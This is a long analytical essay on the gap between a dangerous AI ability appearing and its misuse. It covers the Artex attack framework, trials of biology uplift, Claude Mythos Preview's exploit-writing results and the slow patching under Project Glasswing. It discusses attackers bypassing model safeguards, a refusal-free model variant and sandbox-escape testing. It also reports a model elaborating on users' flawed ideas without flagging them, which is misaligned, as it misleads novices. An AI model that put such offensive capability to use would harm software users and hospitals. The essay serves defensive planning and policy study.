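Artex was misused within two months of its release, which suggests that small groups had been waiting mainly for a convenient scaffold. But cheap and capable open-weight models had also arrived only that spring, so either could have been the last thing they needed.

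The next delay may be shorter because Artex works with any model, so an attacker who already runs it can connect a better model on the day its weights become available. The nine months included time for people to build, publish and learn to use a framework, and attackers won't have to repeat that work. Attackers also did all this with models well behind the frontier. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that continuing progress at the frontier changes the risk for all of them.

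Like the attackers in the espionage campaign, those of autumn 2026 relied on trying ordinary techniques against many neglected systems. A model can fall well short of developers' highest thresholds and still be good enough for this. To warn of such attacks, testers would have to measure how much it costs to use a model to break into an ordinary, badly maintained network.

### Why reports of misuse come late

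In this case officials needed weeks or months to describe what was happening. Attackers were using Artex in August, public reports of abuse had appeared by 8 October, and the FBI issued its alert on 13 November, 10 to 15 weeks after the first known misuse. In November the NCSC dated the rise to September, but it was not apparent to experts on 3 November. Anyone who waited for official confirmation before strengthening a network would have started after the attacks had spread.

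Investigators can seldom tell from an attack whether AI was involved. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the US administration's term for AI, lists signs of the Artex framework. They include very fast bursts of network traffic and the word "artex" in file names or in the label with which software identifies itself to a website. Attackers can change such labels, so investigators will recognise careless users most easily, and the known cases probably understate how widely skilled groups use the framework.

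Reports can also exaggerate. The FBI wrote in its original alert that a compromise of ConnectWise, which provides backup services, had enabled access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The version that Salina Post printed six days later in *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to attempted sign-ins. If most of those attempts failed, there were far fewer victims. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) explains that officials had not linked Artex to any of the outages that affected Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks in mid-November, despite their suspicious timing.

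The share of software flaws that attackers exploit can stay steady while the number they exploit rises. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the share exploited had stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

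The 1.4% also leaves out much of what Artex does. Lists of software flaws cover widely used products and don't usually include a weak password, a leaked key or a missing access check on one company's own website. The FBI found attackers exploiting all three, and such break-ins could multiply while the share stayed at 1.4%.

### Biology on screen and in the laboratory

Four trials from 2025 and 2026 measured how much models help people with biological tasks. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and another for Mythos Preview in April 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory.

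| Trial | Participants | Task | With the model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Small groups, up to two days | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score 63% | 25% with the internet only |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Novices, up to 13 hours per task | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | About 4 times as accurate | Internet only |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, June to August 2025 | Laboratory work that models rebuilding a virus | 5.2% completed the core work | 6.6% with the internet only |
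| Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists, 16 hours | Written protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | 4.3 critical errors | 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 |

The difference between the second and third rows is the best evidence that getting good answers from a model doesn't quickly give people practical ability. On computer-based tasks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those without one, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. In the laboratory, novices with a model were no more likely to complete the work than those without one. The two trials had different participants and tasks, so they can't be compared directly, but the results are what one would expect if physical skill is the main obstacle.

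The laboratory trial leaves open the possibility that models help with such work. People with a model did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without one, though this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a model might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

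In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic used a version of the model without refusals, so the result applies to someone who has already bypassed the safeguards. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and the best protocol had two. The model averaged 4.0 over five runs when it worked on its own with extra tools. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet.

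These groups were small, so a difference of one or two errors between them may be mostly noise. For example, an earlier group of ten using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the ten who used the newer Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 errors as a notable result, but even an average of 1.8 would leave most protocols unusable. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at all 18 points, about 15% of protocols would be free of critical errors at that average, and less than 1% would be at an average of 4.3. Real mistakes probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would raise both figures somewhat. Anthropic also stresses that following a perfect protocol remains difficult even for experts.

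In a second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. More than a dozen experts also tested the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Their most common complaint was that the model tended to suggest complicated methods over simple ones that would work. It also elaborated on users' flawed ideas without pointing out the flaws, which is especially risky for a novice who can't spot them.

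Slow feedback also makes the delay longer in biology than in hacking. An AI agent can see at once that an exploit has failed and try again, while a failed laboratory experiment may take days and leave the experimenter unsure which step went wrong. Each new attempt uses materials, some of which come from suppliers that screen orders. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could not reliably design DNA fragments that both passed such screening and assembled correctly.

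### Whether models can supply practical know-how

The argument for a long delay assumes that models can't supply tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Some evidence suggests that they increasingly can. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of practical virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. Zhang notes that by August 2025 the best models, including open-weight ones, were within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

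In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported a laboratory experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. The experiment shows that a model can improve a laboratory method, but trained people carried out the work, so it doesn't show that a model can make a beginner competent.

The participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and people with today's models might do better. Some of the on-screen evidence also suggests that novices get less from a model than it can offer. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had their help. That gap should shrink as models get better at guiding people who don't know the right questions to ask. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned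 that people may simply not notice its mistakes in an unfamiliar field.

The delay for novices is probably longer in biology than in hacking, since better advice doesn't provide materials or manual skill. But nobody has measured how many months it lasts, and a developer that assumes it will be long could discover too late that it is short. Officials can learn from the many small incidents that hacking produces, whereas the first visible sign of a biological attack might be an outbreak.

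A state with its own laboratories has the shortest delay, because it already has the staff, equipment and materials, and a capable model could be the only thing it lacks. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be still below its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up teams that already had the expertise.

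## One case dated from start to finish: Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-documented case of a developer finding a dangerous ability in a model and holding the model back because of it. The model could find unknown flaws in major software and write working exploits for them without human help. With several assumptions, the public dates are enough to estimate how much warning each group got.

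### What Anthropic found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth fixing.

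The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This 27-year-old error let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

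Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts, not different ways into a browser. In a closely related test in Anthropic's system card, almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of Firefox's normal protections. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

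Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, so a developer probably can't prevent it just by leaving hacking out of training. The ability had limits. Outside testers saw the model fail to take over a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the testers' token limit, so the system card treats them as a lower bound.

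### The dates

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic starts looking for software flaws with an early version |
| 24 February | Staff begin using the model widely |
| Late March | News of the model leaks |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes its results and gives selected partners access |
| April | AISI publishes its test |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 13 May | AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview does better |
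| June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use |
| 22 June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns of faster AI hacking |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |

Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable, but it hasn't given the date a test first showed the hacking ability. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* reproduces a statement that the search for flaws began in February. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues said they had produced their results over the past month. The ability therefore probably became clear between late February and early March.

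Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must act on dangerous abilities, did not require it to restrict the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted it. A company that acted only when its written thresholds required it could have put the model on sale.

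In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah reported that the newer version completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Withholding Mythos Preview did not keep comparable models off the market for long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" AISI's forecast for hacking ability. GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. But AISI mainly tests attacks on simulated networks, so similar results there don't prove that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws in browsers.

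For some time, Anthropic's public models were clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits. In June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) compared models on recently fixed Windows flaws. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, while Opus 4.8, the best public Claude model in the test, built none. Fable 5 followed in June or shortly before. On 23 June, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

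### Whether an open-weight model had caught up by December

The evidence on GLM-5.3 is mixed. Its attacks on six Firefox releases matched part of Mythos Preview's ability, but similar attacks on Chrome failed. It also scores level with closed models from before Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in December, may have closed the gap. Its general scores trail the frontier by only about three months, but they don't measure hacking.

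By early December, an open-weight model could do some of what had worried Anthropic in April, but no test had shown one to be as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting unknown flaws across major software. The calculation below uses 28 August as the earliest reasonable date for an open-weight equivalent. If GLM-5.3 doesn't count as one, the public has already had eight months of warning since the announcement.

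### Four groups, four intervals

The formula for the warning interval needs these inputs:

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic detects the ability | 24 February | Assumed, from the start of wide internal use |
| Partners and government testers learn of it | 31 March | Assumed, since outside testers often get about a week |
| The public learns of it | 7 April | Documented |
| A comparable closed model goes on sale | 23 April | Date documented, equal ability partly measured |
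| An attacker breaks its safeguards | 23 April | Assumed |
| A comparable open-weight model appears | About 28 August | Release documented, equal ability disputed |
| A thief gets the weights | Never | Assumed |
| Ability the tests missed | None, 3 or 10 months' worth | Assumed |

With nothing missed, the intervals are:

| Who | Until misuse of a closed model | Until an open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|
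| Anthropic | 58 days | 185 days |
| Chosen partners | 23 days | 150 days |
| Governments that tested the model | 23 days | 150 days |
| The public | 16 days | 143 days |
| Anyone who waited for the Five Eyes warning | −60 days | 67 days |

The partners also had the model itself, so they could use their time to look for flaws, while the public got only a description. The leak gave outsiders perhaps a week or two of extra notice that the model existed, but the detailed results did not come until 7 April.

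It is pessimistic to assume that someone broke GPT-5.5's safeguards on the first day, but the warning time would change little if they had held for a few days. Whether GPT-5.5 had the ability matters more. If Fable 5 was the first comparable model on general sale, the public had 8 to 12 weeks of warning instead of 16 days.

Weak testing changes the result more. The next table gives the interval before misuse of a closed model, in months, for three amounts of missed ability:

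| Who | None missed | 3 months missed | 10 months missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 | −1.1 | −8.1 |
| Partners and government testers | 0.8 | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| The public | 0.5 | −2.5 | −9.5 |

If the tests missed even two months' worth of ability, nobody had any warning of misuse by a skilled attacker.

There is some evidence that they missed more than that. In Sean Heelan's experiment, GPT-5.2, on sale since 11 December 2025, had already written exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS. This was easier than exploiting a browser, because QuickJS is much simpler. But if the same methods would have worked on major software, the ability was on sale 75 days before Anthropic could have noticed it in Mythos Preview. The testing delay in the formula would then be 4.4 months, the time between the releases of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

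The upper estimate is that a larger budget and second attempts can add ten months. That is less plausible here, because a model from June 2025 would have needed the ability. In the best-known result from around then, o3 only found a Linux flaw, and it had an expert's help. Even Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rarely managed to write a Firefox exploit.

For attackers who need an open-weight model, the length of the lag matters too. The following intervals are for the public, in months, counting the lag from 7 April:

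| Open-weight lag | None missed | 3 months missed | 10 months missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| 7 months | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| 10 months | 10 | 7 | 0 |

In every case, partners and government testers had about a week more warning than the public, and Anthropic had about six weeks more. For example, with a seven-month lag and three months missed, Anthropic had 5.4 months and the public had four. If open-weight developers have to make up the April jump at their old pace, the lag could reach 13.5 months.

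For a skilled attacker who could misuse a closed model, the public's warning probably came somewhere between half a month before the attacker could use the ability and four months after. For attackers who had to wait for open weights, the public had about five months' warning if GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent, and over eight months if it doesn't.

The attacks of autumn 2026 can't show which estimate is right, because they mostly relied on known flaws. An attacker who found an unknown flaw in April could also have used it without anyone noticing.

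### How long defenders need

To use a warning like this one, software makers have to find and fix the flaws, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the fixes. Both take time, and installing fixes is often slower than people expect.

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reported that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to fix other flaws. Moody's, a credit-rating company, based these figures on data from February 2026, so organisations may have become faster since. But half of all cases take longer than the median, and attackers need only one unpatched system.

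Attackers are much quicker. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of the exploitation that the security firm Rapid7 tracked began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers took three days on average to exploit serious flaws, and Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of incidents (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Attackers were therefore already outpacing defenders before most attackers used AI.

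| Task | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Mozilla ships a Firefox fix after its code becomes public | 19 days |
| Microsoft's automatic service offers a fix to 90% of enrolled Windows devices | 7 days |
| An organisation fixes a flaw that attackers are exploiting | 87 days |
| An organisation fixes another known flaw | 107 days |

The first two figures come from Xiao and colleagues and describe unusually well-run systems. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. But Mythos Preview took less than an hour to build its first Firefox exploit from a fix, and the eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. In the past, attackers often needed weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

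Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw to a program's maintainers on 7 April. If they took 90 days to fix it, the standard period before Anthropic publishes details, and an organisation then took the median 107 days to install the fix, its system would be safe on 21 October. That is almost two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If Anthropic had reported the flaw on 24 February, when its own interval began, the system would have been safe on 9 September, still 12 days after the weights came out. Many fixes go faster, but the 16 days before GPT-5.5's release would not have been enough even for a typical Firefox fix.

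### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start. It let twelve large technology partners and some open-source developers use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and set up three levels of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

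Finding flaws went quickly, but fixing them didn't. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public records up to 2 November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
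|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger, and the number marked fixed rose by only 15.

These figures probably make the programme look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had answered the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, which may be where the programme helped most. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the debate, though Cornelißen agrees with its individual numbers.

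Even by the higher count, the backlog is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had fixed 629. Between those dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At this pace, fixing the flaws still open in November would take almost four years, even if no more reports arrived. The backlog may clear sooner, because some of those reports will turn out to be wrong and Anthropic describes the number of fixes as a lagging indicator.

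Checking is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but could review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take nearly two more years. Anthropic therefore began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for them.

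This moved the work to people who were often already overstretched. Longform.social reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 to be assessed or published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision.

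Early attempts to have AI fix flaws have gone poorly, though it may eventually take over more of this work. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, difficult flaws under varied conditions. The models often blocked only some of the ways to attack, or changed how the program behaved. The sample is small, but it suggests that reliable fixes won't come as fast as reports of new flaws.

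VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws weren't very useful, or that defenders fixed them in time. It is weak evidence about the thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't published.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to respond within days to flaws found with AI. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. Word of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites had installed the fixes.

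The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

The response worked well in those first five days, partly because the flaws were well publicised and website owners knew they had to act. Some could also reduce the danger before installing anything. A small company is unlikely to take its website offline for each of the thousands of less publicised flaws in Anthropic's ledger. The researchers in the PHP case used models from two other companies, so restricting one model doesn't determine when a flaw comes to light.

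### What to do with the time

Toner would use the adaptation buffer to build defences. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner argues against these as permanent controls but supports some of them as a way to gain a year or two.

The Glasswing record is the strongest evidence against Toner's argument. Defenders had a capable model, a public warning and strong reasons to hurry, yet after seven months they had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws in open-source software. Toner acknowledges that the buffer might be too short or the necessary changes too hard. Her proposal also includes plans for recovering from large attacks, which don't depend on fixing every flaw. On 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours and put fewer systems on the public internet,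 according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Organisations can disconnect systems even if their software is never fixed, as a hospital might with an old server.

Ee and Kraprayoon, in the legal and security journal Lawfare, want far more defenders to benefit from powerful models. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. Under their plan, governments would choose the most important organisations to help, pay for tools that work in places such as hospitals and water plants, and send engineers to install them. One US programme already puts over $40 million into automated repair tools for hospitals.

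Wider access also gives criminals more accounts to steal and more insiders to bribe. And if the new users mainly look for flaws, they will add to the maintainers' backlog. Ee and Kraprayoon address the backlog by prioritizing tools for sorting reports, fixing software and responding to attacks. Their answer to theft and bribery is weaker, though giving defenders a finished tool exposes less than giving them an unrestricted model. Their plan also takes longer to carry out than any of the closed-model intervals calculated above, so governments would have to start before the next warning.

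Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, believes attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Chismon argues that an attack gives a clear signal of success, which suits an automated system, while defenders work on live systems and often can't tell whether an action has helped. An attacker can try again after a failed exploit, but a defender's AI that changes a firewall rule might cut off the company's staff, causing the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve the change.

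Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way for developers to find errors before release. Their view conflicts only slightly with Chismon's, because Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, and Chismon recommends low-risk uses of AI now while researchers work on safer automated defence. Chismon's view fits the evidence better for an interval of weeks or months.

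The remaining option is to slow the release or spread of the models, which is appealing when fixes take months. In this case, Anthropic held back its model, but that gave the public only 16 days before a rival sold something comparable. To give organisations the median 107 days, every company with a similar model would have had to wait about three months longer. The US government's voluntary scheme of June 2026 allows for up to 30 days, which would still have left organisations with less than half of the 107 days.

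People who favour slowing down can reply that this shows only that one company can't do it alone. A delay shared by all the leading developers would have helped, and an extra month before an open-weight release would give defenders time against attackers who can't misuse closed models. But delay also means that outsiders know less about what AI can do, as AI Futures Notes objected. One security researcher, for example, told Axios that he uses frontier models to see which abilities are coming next.

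Much of the delay in this case came after a flaw had been found, so slowing release would help most if developers and governments used the time to pay for checking flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes. Spending the extra months mainly on finding more flaws would do little to protect hospitals and water companies.

### How far the case applies to other abilities

Hacking is close to the best case for early detection. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so Anthropic's staff could test thousands of attempts. In biology, experts may need to grade a written plan, and a laboratory trial can take months. A developer that waits for firm evidence will therefore detect a biological ability later than a hacking ability.

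Attackers probably need longer in biology too, but defenders have no equivalent of a software update. They would need vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring and checks on DNA orders, some of which take years to build. Toner thought OpenAI's February 2025 warning had already started this period for help with known pathogens. Five months would be useful for fixing a browser but too short to develop and distribute most medical defences.

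Restricted access would also work differently for a model that can design a pathogen. Microsoft can use Mythos Preview to fix a flaw in Windows, which protects everyone who installs the update. A public health agency might use the pathogen model to help with treatments, but it wouldn't gain an equally direct way to protect people. Holding such a model back could therefore be more useful than it was for hacking, even if few defenders got to use it.

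The estimate applies least well to abilities that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic already had a team looking for software flaws, so it probably noticed the model's ability to find them within days or weeks of getting the model. But it did not tell HAWK's designers about the model's attack until June, after partners had had access for weeks. In such a case, people with access could have used the ability before anyone warned of it, and longer internal testing would help only if someone happened to try the right task.
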